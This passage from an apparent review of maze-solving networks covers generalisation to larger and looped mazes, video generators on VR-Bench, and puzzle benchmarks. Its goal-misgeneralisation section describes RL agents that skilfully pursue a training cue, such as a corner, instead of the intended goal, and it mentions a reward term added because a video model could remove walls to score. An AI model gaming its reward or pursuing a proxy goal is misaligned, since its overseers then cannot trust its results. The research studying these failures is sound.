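Spitznagel and Keuper tried to avoid this by adding a penalty that depends only on the path's length, so it treats all shortest paths alike. But the other two parts of their training score compare the answer with the one stored path, so they still penalise a network that chooses a different shortest path.

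*Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about robots, which often have several good ways to do a task, but it includes an experiment with 9×9 mazes. The researchers built mazes in which two or more routes have the same length and meet only at their ends. In "ring" mazes the two routes run round a rectangle, in "staircase" mazes they wind without crossing, and "comb" mazes have more than two parallel corridors.

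Cercola and colleagues' network first produces a plan, a reduced picture of the solution path made of 144 numbers, and then converts it into moves. It produces the plan by diffusion, refining random noise as video generators do. Because the noise differs between attempts, the network can draw different routes through the same maze. For comparison, they used the same mazes to train a version that learns by minimising squared error and always produces the same plan for a given maze.

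They tested the networks on 200 new ring and staircase mazes. In 16 attempts at each maze, the diffusion version found both routes, while the fixed version kept to one. One route is enough to solve a maze, but an alternative is useful if that route later turns out to be closed. In another test, they forbade one route and told the system only whether each attempt had succeeded. A small added program learned from these results which plans to prefer and raised success to 100%, without any change to the network that produced the plans.

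The results show that a network doesn't have to average equally good answers, but not that it has a general way of dealing with loops. Cercola and colleagues trained and tested on the same layouts at the same size, with a single training run for each, and the training set had thousands of mazes that centred on the choice between routes. A stronger test would mix equal and unequal routes, so that the network would have to tell which loops offer a choice between equally good routes.

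### Can one network handle both loops and size?

Etcheverry and colleagues tested both larger mazes and mazes with loops, but with separate networks. They trained the first on perfect (loop-free) 9×9 mazes, and it solved mazes of 201×201 squares. They trained the second on Maze-Hard, where loops are common and every path is at least 110 squares long, and it did well on new mazes of the same size.

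The two networks also seem to work differently. In the perfect mazes, the first network's activity spread along all the corridors, then waves travelled back from the dead ends and cleared them. Etcheverry and colleagues call this a seemingly exact pathfinding algorithm, but it looks much like dead-end filling, and larger perfect mazes can't show whether it is anything more. In a Maze-Hard example, the second network first settled on a valid path that was too long, then found a shorter one, and finally the shortest. Dead-end filling can't shorten a path in this way. The natural next step would be to test the second network on larger looped mazes, since this kind of cellular automaton can run on a grid of any size.

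*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) gives the clearest account of what dead-end filling lacks. Its dead-end-filling solver, which has only 18 learned numbers, solved all 1,000 test mazes in Maze-Unique but none in Maze-Hard. It failed on Maze-Hard because choosing between the two sides of a loop depends on the distance to the goal, and the solver has nowhere to store distances.

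They then added a hidden layer with one value *z* for each open square. The solver repeatedly updates every value by the rule

```
new z = (sum of z over the open neighbours, plus 1 at the goal) / m
```

where *m* is a learned number greater than 4. All the values start at zero. A square *d* steps from the goal first gets a positive value after *d* + 1 updates, and the values end up smaller the farther a square is from the goal. Each square can then point to the neighbour with the largest weight, which depends mainly on *z*. These pointers form a tree with the goal at its root. The extra layer in effect turns the looped maze into a perfect one, and dead-end filling can do the rest.

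The extended solver has 29 learned numbers, including a few that encode which direction the reference program takes when two are equally good. After less than 30 seconds of training, it reproduced the stored path in 999 of the 1,000 Maze-Hard test mazes. It got the same score in three separate training runs and failed on the same maze each time.

The result confirms that distance was the missing information, but it doesn't show that a network would learn it from examples. Hoover and colleagues designed the distance layer themselves, and they describe learning such quantities without knowing the task in advance as an open problem. Even the original dead-end filling depended partly on their choice to start with every open square marked. On every maze they used for development, an empty answer scored better than the correct path by the solver's learned measure.

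The extended solver may also have trouble with much larger mazes. Along a plain corridor, *z* shrinks by a factor of more than 3.7 with each square. After about 540 squares, it would be too small to store in the usual double-precision format, and paths in a 99×99 depth-first maze can be longer than that. Storing the logarithm of *z* instead should avoid this limit.

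## How well does skill carry over to new obstacles, shapes and appearances?

An experimenter can also change the type of obstacle, the shape of the cells, or only the colours of the picture. New colours don't change the correct path, so a network that fails because of them may still be good at finding paths.

### Walls, blocked cells and hazards

A maze wall separates two adjacent cells, and most mazes have so many walls that only narrow corridors remain. The maps that researchers use for robots and video games instead have blocked cells scattered in open space. Hazards, such as the lakes in Newman and colleagues' grids, are cells that a player can enter but must avoid.

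A search program handles all three the same way, by deleting the forbidden cells or connections and searching what is left. The difference matters more for a network that learns by acting, because an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and can try again, while one that walks into a hazard has failed. For a video generator, every wall is in effect a hazard, because nothing stops the generator from drawing a ball that rolls straight through.

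In open space, the difficulty depends on how many cells are blocked:

```
3 of 35 blocked        12 of 35 blocked

S . . # . . .          S . . # . . .
. . . . . . .          # # . # . # .
. # . . . . .          . . . # . # .
. . . . # . .          . # # # . # .
. . . . . . G          . . . . . # G
```

On the left, a player who only moves right or down can't get stuck and reaches G in 10 moves. On the right, the obstacles have started to form corridors, and the only route takes 22 moves and leads away from G twice.

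On a very large grid with randomly blocked cells and only horizontal and vertical moves, there is often a route between opposite corners that never leads away from the goal, as long as fewer than about 30% of the cells are blocked. Above about 41%, there is usually no route at all. A test with 10% of cells blocked therefore barely tests path-finding, and random obstacles force long detours only in a narrow range of densities. Density probably matters mainly through these detours, which fits what Newman and colleagues found about path length.

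### Planners that learn from open grids

Value iteration is a standard way to plan on a grid. It gives each cell a value and repeatedly updates all the values by the rule

```
new value of a cell = highest, over all moves from it, of
                      (reward for the move + value of the cell it leads to)
```

Value iteration repeatedly updates an estimate of the total reward each move will lead to. After enough rounds, a player can reach the goal by always choosing the move with the highest total. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) built this calculation into a neural network that learns the rewards and the effects of moves from examples. The network did better on new maps than an ordinary image-processing network, but the new maps came from the same distribution as the training maps.

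Later work found weaknesses in the network. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) points out that it allows every move in every cell, so it can't represent a wall as impassable and has to learn to avoid collisions. After training on 4,000 mazes, it often got trapped at a local optimum and stopped moving. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022), the same design failed on ten new mazes with winding tunnels. That test was rather harsh, because the network had trained on at most 40 mazes, compared with 5,000 in the original work.

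Most newer planners use a network only to guide an ordinary search algorithm, usually A\*. A\* always continues from the cell with the lowest *g* + *h*, where *g* is the distance travelled from the start and *h* is the estimated distance to the goal. The network in *Path Planning using Neural A\* Search* (2020) learned to assign high costs to groups of obstacles that form dead ends and low costs to the routes around them.

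*TransPath* (2022) improves the estimate *h* instead. For each cell, its network predicts a correction factor:

```
correction factor = distance to the goal if there were no obstacles
                    -----------------------------------------------
                               true distance to the goal
```

Counting only horizontal and vertical moves, the factor at S is 1 in the left-hand grid above and 10/22, or 0.45, in the right-hand one. A\* gets its new estimate by dividing the obstacle-free distance by the predicted factor. *TransPath* reports good results on an unseen city map and an unseen game map, but says that generalisation may fail on layouts as complex as mazes. This may be because the factors in mazes are so small, typically about 0.1 between opposite corners of a 100×100 depth-first maze.

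Ananikian, Drozdov and Yakovlev (2026), in *UPath*, ran the fullest test of new obstacle layouts. They trained a similar network on 64×64 grids with only three simple kinds of random obstacles:

- In the first kind, each cell is open with probability 0.5. This leaves most of the map connected because the player can also move diagonally.
- In the second, the density varies from map to map. About one map in ten has fewer than 20% of its cells blocked, and one in ten has more than 80%.
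- In the third, the obstacles lie inside randomly placed circles, squares, crosses and other shapes, with open space around them.

The network was then tested on 20,000 problems from ten other map generators, with both realistic layouts and artificial patterns. Compared with A\* using the obstacle-free distance, the new planner examined up to 2.2 times fewer cells, and its paths were on average about 3% longer than the shortest ones. It also beat earlier learned planners. The training maps contained no buildings, streets or mazes, so this is good evidence that training on varied random obstacles can prepare a network for unfamiliar layouts.

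However, A\* finds a route whenever one exists, even if the estimates are poor, so a bad prediction can only slow the search or lengthen the path. A network that draws the path itself has no such guarantee. The broader training also seems to have a drawback. According to Ananikian and colleagues, *TransPath* had reduced the search up to fourfold on maps like those it trained on, with paths within 0.3% of the shortest.

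### VR-Bench and its five kinds of maze

VR-Bench, the benchmark that Wan and colleagues introduced in November 2025, tests video generators on several kinds of obstacle. It has five types of maze:

- regular mazes, on a square grid with walls;
- irregular mazes, with curved paths;
- 3D mazes, made of stacked cubes joined by ladders;
- Trapfield, an open grid in which the ball must avoid squares marked with crosses;
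- Sokoban, in which the ball has to push a box to the goal.

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned the 5-billion-weight version of Wan 2.2 separately on each type of maze. Before fine-tuning, the model had no exact matches on any type. Afterwards, its exact-match rate was 33.3% on regular mazes, 56.9% on irregular ones, 38.9% on Trapfield, 65.3% on 3D mazes and 4.2% on Sokoban. These rates are multiples of 1/72, so each probably comes from 72 mazes.

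They also tested each fine-tuned model on the other four types and concluded that the models had acquired transferable reasoning abilities. The model trained on Trapfield brought the ball to the goal in 93.1% of regular mazes, more than the model trained on regular mazes (76.4%). But it had no exact matches there, and on average it followed only the first 10.9% of the correct path before going wrong. The benchmark's success rate ignores walls, so the model probably moved the ball to the goal without regard for them. The best exact-match score for any model on a type it wasn't trained on was 5.6%, across 20 combinations.

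Changing the maze type also changes the colours. The standard regular mazes have a red ball and blue walls, while Trapfield has a blue ball and red traps. A fairer test would draw the same layout in both styles, which is easy because walls in a maze image, like traps, are squares to avoid.

### Two models called Wan-R1

Two different models are called Wan-R1. Wan and colleagues trained theirs by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating videos of correct solutions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (March 2026), in *Wan-R1*, started from a supervised model and continued training it with reinforcement learning (RL).

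In the RL stage, the model makes eight videos of each maze and a program tracks the ball in each one. The reward is

```
0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × precision + 0.2 × fidelity
```

where precision is the share of the path that is correct before the first mistake, and fidelity measures how well the maze itself stays unchanged. Training makes videos that score above the average of their group more likely. The fidelity term is there because a model could otherwise earn a high score by removing walls partway through the video.

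Both papers report what happened when the training stage used only Easy mazes. Medium and Hard mazes can be larger (7×7 instead of 5×5), with more branches and obstacles. These are the percentages of exact matches:

| Maze type | Supervised: Easy | Medium | Hard | RL: Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 66.7 | 29.2 |
| Irregular | 83.3 | 66.7 | 54.2 | 79.2 | 45.8 | 20.8 |
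| Trapfield | 62.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 79.2 | 100.0 | 75.9 |
| 3D | 41.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 87.5 | 95.8 | 91.7 |
| Sokoban | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 12.5 | 4.2 |

The RL model did much better than the supervised model on harder mazes of every type except irregular ones, where the supervised model was ahead at every level. (*Wan-R1* reports 68.4% precision on Hard irregular mazes for the RL model in its text, but its table lists that figure for the supervised model.) Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/24, so each probably comes from only 24 mazes. The 95% interval for the RL model's 29.2% on Hard regular mazes runs from 15% to 49%.

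It is also unclear whether the RL model was trained only on Easy mazes. Its exact-match scores, averaged over the three levels, are 61.1% on regular mazes and 30.6% on Sokoban, the same as those of the RL model in the paper's main comparison. The choice of training levels made a large difference to the supervised method on regular mazes, where it scored 33.3% after training on all levels and an average of 1.4% after training on Easy alone. If the RL training started from the supervised model trained on all levels, the Medium and Hard mazes in that model's training data could explain part of the RL model's advantage.

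### Does success on harder levels rule out memorising?

Wan and colleagues conclude from the supervised model's results that the model "does not simply memorize small or low-complexity layouts" and has learned a reasoning procedure that transfers. Liu and colleagues take the same results as a sign that supervised training encourages memorisation.

Simple lookup can't explain the model's score of 54.2% on Hard irregular mazes, at least for those that were actually larger than the training mazes. Memorisation is still a reasonable concern, because the supervised training showed each video 500 times.

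Wan and colleagues generated all three levels with their own program, so a shortcut based on that program's typical corridor shapes or goal positions could work at every level. Success on these levels therefore wouldn't show that the model has a general method. A stronger test would use mazes from a different generator, or add loops if the training mazes had none.

For regular mazes, the results on harder levels are even weaker evidence of generalisation. The supervised model brought the ball to the goal in 58.3% of Hard regular mazes, up from 4.2% before fine-tuning, which Wan and colleagues count as generalisation. But it had no exact matches at that level, and its precision was 6.0%. It seems to have learned that the ball should end up at the goal without learning how to get it there.

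Liu and colleagues' claim that the supervised model memorised its training mazes is not well supported. The model scored zero even on new Easy regular mazes, but a model that had failed to learn the task would do the same. To show memorisation, they would need to compare its scores on the training mazes with its scores on new mazes of the same kind.

### New textures

VR-Bench also draws its mazes in different styles, called skins. In one skin that Newman and colleagues list, a white rabbit has to cross grass to reach carrots, with grey rocks as walls. In another, a red circle has to reach a green square, and in a third, a green circle has to reach a red circle. A model that had learned "red moves to green" from the second skin would move the wrong object in the third.

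Both papers trained on one skin and tested on two others, again measuring exact matches:

| Maze type | Supervised: training skin | New skins | RL: training skin | New skins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3 | 1.4 and 23.6 | 61.1 | 31.9 |
| Irregular | 56.9 | 22.2 and 15.3 | 47.9 | 12.3 |
| Trapfield | 38.9 | 9.7 and 0.0 | 90.3 | 0.0 |
| 3D | 65.3 | 43.1 and 50.0 | 94.4 | 79.2 |
| Sokoban | 4.2 | 0.0 and 1.4 | 30.6 | 0.0 |

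Liu and colleagues list identical results for the two new skins on every maze type and measure. This is very unlikely unless they pooled the results or copied one column by mistake. Because the results are identical, the table gives one figure for both skins.

They conclude that RL makes the model attend to the structure of the maze instead of its surface. The 3D results fit this, but the Trapfield results contradict it. On Trapfield, the RL model's score fell from 90.3% to zero, and the ball reached the goal in 1.4% of the videos, down from 100%. If the model had still recognised the ball and the goal but overlooked the traps, the ball would have reached the goal far more often.

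Variety in training probably matters more than the choice between supervised learning and RL. The video model in *Thinking in Frames* trained with 40 different icons and did almost as well with new ones.

### Hexagons, circles and hedges

In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) asked Sora-2 to draw a red line between two dots in mazes with different cell shapes: 50 square, 50 hexagonal and 50 circular. It solved 20 of the square mazes and none of the others. With 0 successes in 50, its true success rate on each of those two shapes is probably below 7%, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

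They conclude that Sora-2's reasoning struggles to adapt to more complex shapes. This may be true, but their scoring requires an unbroken line in the last frame, with no red pixel touching a wall. A slightly careless line is more likely to touch a curved or slanted wall than a straight one, so some failures could be due to poor drawing rather than poor reasoning. Sora-2 did no worse on the curved paths of VR-Bench's irregular mazes. It reached the goal about as often there (72.2%) as in regular mazes, and had slightly more exact matches (5.6%). A human check of the failed hexagonal and circular mazes would show how many of the routes were essentially right.

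Appearance can also hold a model back when it has had no special training. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of three buckets a ball would land in after rolling down ramps. The original pictures were simple sketches. An image editor turned the ball into a billiard ball and the ramps into wooden shelves, without moving anything. With the edited pictures, Google's Veo 3.1 improved from 41.3% to 59.3%, compared with 33% for guessing. Versions with depth but unnatural textures gave most models no significant improvement, so realism seems to have mattered more than depth.

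Geirhos, Li and colleagues also improved Veo 3.1's results on mazes by changing how the mazes looked. One successful version looked like a recording of an arcade game, so a photographic style isn't always best. But they chose the highest-scoring of 20 versions for each task, which probably inflates the gains.

Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same idea in November 2026. They turned depth-first mazes of three sizes into realistic aerial views of hedge mazes, in which a person in red walks along gravel paths to a cyan circle. Because the image editor could add or close a passage by accident, they made several versions of each maze and checked the final 50 at each size by hand. Their scoring program corrects for camera movement, allows for small gaps in the red trail and uses the best frame of the video.

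On the two smaller sizes, most of the errors that Google's Omni 1.1 still made were problems such as the maze changing during the video or a second walker appearing, rather than wrong routes. On the largest mazes, five solved examples significantly reduced the error, but it didn't fall steadily as examples were added. The experiment doesn't compare the hedge mazes with plain drawings of the same layouts, so it can't show how much the realism helped.

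### Signs that mislead

Godin-Dubois, Miras and Kononova (2024) built AMaze, a reinforcement-learning environment in which some signs can mislead the agent. The agent sees only the walls of its current cell, the direction it came from and any sign in the cell. At junctions on the correct path, a clue points the right way. A trap replaces a clue and points to a dead end. A lure appears in a corridor and points backwards or into a wall, so it is easy to recognise as false. In the published experiment, the agent received each kind of sign as a different number (1 for clues, 0.5 for traps and 0.25 for lures), so it could learn which ones to trust.

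Godin-Dubois and colleagues trained agents in three ways and tested them on 18 unseen mazes. The first group trained on a single difficult maze in four rotations. The second progressed gradually from easy mazes to that maze. For the third, a person chose the next mazes and the most promising agents during training. With PPO, a common learning algorithm, the three groups' median success rates were 33%, 62% and 67%. With A2C, another common one, they were 34%, 26% and 51%, so gradual training isn't always an advantage.

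A second test gave the agents every possible input, one at a time, and checked which move they chose. Nearly all agents handled empty corridors and lures correctly, so their mistakes were with clues and traps. PPO agents did better on clues and A2C agents on traps. Overall accuracy varied little, with medians between 71.5% and 75.5%, even though success in whole mazes varied widely. This may be partly because errors accumulate over a whole maze, and because some of the possible inputs may never occur in real mazes.

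AMaze requires very little planning, because the sign in the current cell usually determines the right move. A low score there mostly reflects a failure to read signs.

### Telling a failure to see from a failure to plan

For the video models trained on VR-Bench, a new type of maze did the most damage, eliminating almost all exact matches. New textures came next, with effects ranging from a modest drop on 3D mazes to complete failure on Trapfield. Harder levels often did less damage, at least to the RL model. This order depends on the training, and a model trained on many textures but only short paths would probably show the reverse.

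Testing a model on the same layouts in a familiar and an unfamiliar style can show whether its trouble lies in perception or planning. The planning problem is identical, so any difference in performance must come from the appearance. If the mazes in the new skins were about as hard as the others, the RL model's collapse on Trapfield is therefore a failure of perception. Its decline from 87.5% to 29.2% on regular mazes happened without a change of skin, so planning is a more likely cause, though the fixed length of the clips may also have contributed.

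A second useful check is to block every side branch, which leaves a single corridor from start to goal. AMaze can generate such mazes, under the label "trivial". The model still has to recognise the walls and move along the whole path, but it has no choices to make. If it fails, the problem is in seeing the maze, drawing the path or the length of the clip. If it succeeds but fails once the branches are reopened, it can follow a path but can't find the right one. This check would suit the hexagonal and circular mazes used to test Sora-2, because the existing scores can't distinguish a wrong route from a line that touches a wall.

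## Can a network solve the maze and still head for the wrong goal?

An agent can see a maze correctly, plan a good route and follow it, yet still end up in the wrong place. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills when conditions differ from training, but pursues a cue that merely accompanied the goal in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that learn from rewards, but Knutson and colleagues also apply the term to DT-Net's failures on looped mazes.

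In the maze below, suppose that a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, that the cheese was always at K in training, and that the test moves it to C:

```
. . . # . # K
. # # # . # .
. # . . . . .
. # . # # # #
. . X . . . .
. # # # . # #
S . . # . . C
```

An agent that learned to look for cheese reaches C in 5 moves. An agent that learned to go to the upper right corner reaches K in 6, the fewest possible, but gets no reward. The two routes separate at X. An agent that had only memorised a sequence of moves might bump into walls and reach neither, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability. They consider this less dangerous than skilled pursuit of the wrong goal, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

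### The cheese that was always in the corner

Langosco and colleagues took their mazes from Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. Procgen generates each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, and the agent sees it as a small colour image. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they tested the agent with the cheese in random places, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

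They then trained more agents, with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region in that corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere, but the agents still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later examined the same agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Those trained with a region of 1×1 or 2×2 squares did not go for cheese outside the upper right 5×5 squares. The agent trained with a 5×5 region reached such cheese in 71.4% of the mazes where it had to choose between cheese and corner.

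### What the network did with the cheese

Mini and colleagues studied this last agent closely. Its network has 3.5 million weights and, about halfway through, 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By moving the cheese and looking at the channels, they found 11 that tracked the cheese's position.

To check that these channels affected the agent's choices, they replaced the numbers in them with numbers recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the junction between the two routes changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, along with some other information.

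Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese there worked better, so other parts of the network must also encode the cheese's location. The network evidently registered where the cheese was, even when the agent went to the corner instead, as it sometimes did.

Three distances helped to predict which way it would go:

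- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner;
- the number of steps from the junction to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. Together they predicted its choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others reduced it by less than a percentage point.

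Mini and colleagues highlight the third distance because an efficient planner would take only the number of steps into account. They suggest that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. The evidence that this distance matters is weaker than for the other two. Among 13 agents trained with different cheese regions, its effect was zero or reversed in four, while the effects of the other two distances had the same direction in every agent.

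### Colour or shape?

In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random so that position was not a cue. The test mazes instead contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The gem is the wrong goal only if the designer cared about shape, because the training reward was equally consistent with seeking lines and seeking yellow things.

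Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. Shrinking the picture to the size the agent receives made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler version with 5×5 mazes and clearly visible objects, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still chose the yellow gem over a red line, so the flaw doesn't explain the result.

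However, when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. This is probably because a network receives a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the green channel, where a green line also shows up. Another agent may rely on the red channel. Both do equally well in training, and which one training produces depends on the seed. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of channel.

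Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much broader test and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained agents on 8×8 grids to reach an object such as a red cross, then offered them 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair. An agent trained on a red cross mainly chose crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly chose red objects. Black, also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

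Brown and Young trained many of their agents in two stages with different goals, and features of the first goal still attracted these agents after the second stage. They also built a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage. They trained each agent with only one seed, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than the results for any single agent. Together with the earlier experiments, these findings make it unsafe to assume that a network will favour colour, or shape, in a new test.

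### Building mazes that separate a goal from its cues

To test for goal misgeneralisation, list every feature that coincides with the goal in training, then build mazes in which each of them comes apart from it. Suppose that the goal in training was always a red ring in the upper right corner. The table shows where four possible rules lead:

| Test maze | Go to the red ring | Go to anything red | Go to any ring | Go to the corner |
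|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring in the corner, as in training | Red ring | Red ring | Red ring | Red ring |
| Red ring elsewhere, corner empty | Red ring | Red ring | Red ring | Corner |
| Red ring and red cross, both elsewhere | Red ring | Either | Red ring | Corner |
| Red ring and blue ring, both elsewhere | Red ring | Red ring | Either | Corner |

The first row can't reveal any fault. The second can reveal only whether the network has learned the rule about the corner, and the last two are needed to test for rules about colour and shape. Every maze here contains the true goal, so there is always a right answer, unlike in the choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The two objects should be equally far from the start and swap places in half of the mazes.

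Measuring how often the agent reaches the true goal reveals the fault. Measuring only how efficiently it moves to any target would give full marks to the agent that goes to K in the first maze of this section. Efficiency is still worth recording to identify the kind of fault, since an agent that has lost its skill does badly on both measures, while one with the wrong goal does badly only on the first.

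Langosco and colleagues quantified this distinction by calculating whether a path better fits an agent heading for some square or a simple device that reacts to whatever is in front of it. They found a 99.99% probability of an agent for artificial paths that led efficiently to the wrong place, and 7% for paths that imitated a loss of skill. The method works on a small grid with a known list of possible goals, but they say it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

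Chance hits and timeouts can distort the scores. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek added an invisible object to their mazes, agents on their way to the visible one stepped on it about 20% of the time. Even an agent that ignores the goal would score about 20% in those mazes. In a perfect maze, you can avoid these chance hits by discarding layouts in which the goal lies on the way to the cue. Brown and Young also counted the runs in which the agent reached neither object within 200 steps. Without that count, an agent that reaches one object in 3% of runs and the other in 1% would seem to have a strong preference.

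Two parts of the same agent can also learn different cues. CoinRun, another Procgen game, has an agent run and jump from left to right towards a coin, which in training was always at the far end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. To find out whether it had learned to move right or to go to the wall, they made the wall passable. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent carried on through it, which suggests it had learned to move right. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall.

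*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that received each grid as text and moved one step at a time. Mirroring or rotating the grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model wasn't simply favouring one corner or direction. The researchers then added a key to the grid but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs, compared with about half expected if it had no preference.

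This is milder than goal misgeneralisation, since the model nearly always reached the goal in the grids with a single useless key. But it shows that success rates can miss an attraction that barely hinders the agent. A more sensitive test gives the agent two equally good routes, with the suspected cue on one of them.

As with any test for shortcuts, the experimenter has to think of the right cues. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes how to avoid this for small problems by training the agent as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. In its example, the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid, and a reader can spot the fault in the tree without designing test mazes. A tree that worked from the pixels of a picture would be far harder to read.

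### How many exceptions does training need?

The obvious remedy is to separate the goal from its cue in some of the training levels. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and that randomising more levels reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position within the last 20% of every training level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

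But 2% isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on mazes with the cheese usually in the top left corner, and varied the share of mazes in which it was elsewhere. With ordinary training, agents learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese until this share reached about 10%. When the cheese usually lay on a dish instead, separating the two in 1% of mazes was enough to stop agents from learning to head for the dish.

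Placing the cheese away from the corner in a small share of training mazes can fail to teach an agent to seek the cheese. Suppose each maze is worth between 0 and 1 point, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of them. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most α points per maze on average. If α is 0.01, it scores within 1% of a perfect agent, and training may well stop before it learns to do otherwise.

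Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore changed which mazes the agent practises on. They used a quantity called regret:

```
regret = best possible score in this maze − the agent's score in it
```

An agent that always takes an efficient route to the corner has zero regret in ordinary mazes and high regret in the exceptions. Training that keeps returning to high-regret mazes therefore gives the agent far more practice on the exceptions. In tests where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of mazes were exceptions. The strongest method also made small changes to stored mazes and used a search algorithm to compute the best possible score exactly. It worked well at every nonzero share of exceptions tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

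They also kept the walls and the start of one maze fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained with the stronger methods, or with larger shares of exceptions, found the cheese in more of these positions. A map of these results is a useful addition to an average score because it shows where an agent stops looking for the goal.

Exact regret is easy to compute in a maze but not in most other tasks. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated it from the best score the agent had achieved so far, the results were less reliable. With this estimate, the maze-editing method did worse than ordinary training in a harder game, in which the mouse collects keys to open chests. Regret also can't help if training never produces an exception. The editing method could still prevent the fault in that case, but only if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

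If no exceptions are available before an agent goes into use, the agent could ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) explores this in CoinRun, with an expert who can take over. The approach depends on the agent recognising that something has changed, which is probably hard for an agent that has learned to ignore the coin.

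## What have matrix puzzles such as RAVEN shown about shortcuts and unseen rules?

An agent trained in mazes can learn to go to a corner because the cheese was always there during training. Networks found a similar shortcut in RAVEN, a popular set of visual puzzles, which they could solve using only the answer choices, without the question. With these puzzles, experimenters can also withhold a particular rule during training and then check whether the network can apply it, which is hard to do with mazes.

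### A worked example

The puzzles are modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936. Each one is a 3×3 grid of pictures, called panels, with the last panel missing. In this example, every panel contains one shape with a size and a shade of grey, both given as numbers:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle, size 1, shade 2 | Square, size 2, shade 3 | Pentagon, size 3, shade 5 |
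| Pentagon, size 2, shade 1 | Triangle, size 3, shade 5 | Square, size 4, shade 6 |
| Square, size 3, shade 4 | Pentagon, size 4, shade 3 | ? |

The attributes shape, size and shade each follow their own rule along the rows. Every row has a triangle, a square and a pentagon in some order. Size goes up by one from each panel to the next. The third panel's shade is the sum of the first two panels' shades. The missing panel is therefore a triangle of size 5 and shade 7.

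The solver chooses from eight candidate answers, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. Nobody tells the solver what the rules are or which attributes follow one. In harder puzzles, some attributes vary at random as a distraction.

### Withholding rules in PGM

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, built the first large set of such puzzles for testing generalisation, called Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM). Their program first chooses one to four triples, each made up of a rule, a type of object (shapes or lines) and an attribute. For example, the triple [progression, shape, colour] means the grey level of the shapes steadily increases. The other rules are "consistent union", the rule for shapes in the example above, and the logical operations AND, OR and XOR. Under XOR, a position in the third panel is filled if exactly one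 of the first two panels has something there.

There are 29 possible triples. Since the program records which ones it used, Barrett and colleagues could control exactly what a network saw in training. They made eight versions of the dataset, called regimes, each with 1.2 million training puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles:

- **Neutral:** nothing is withheld, so this is an in-distribution test.
- **Interpolation:** size and colour have ten possible values each. Training uses every second value, and the test uses the ones in between.
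- **Extrapolation:** training uses the lower half of the values, and the test uses the upper half.
- **Held-out attribute pairs:** there are 20 pairs of attributes that can follow rules in the same puzzle. Four of these pairs occur together only in the test.
- **Held-out pairs of triples:** the same idea with whole triples. Of 400 possible pairs, 40 occur only in the test.
- **Held-out triples:** seven of the 29 triples occur only in the test. A network might have met progressions in size and XOR in colour, but never a progression in colour.
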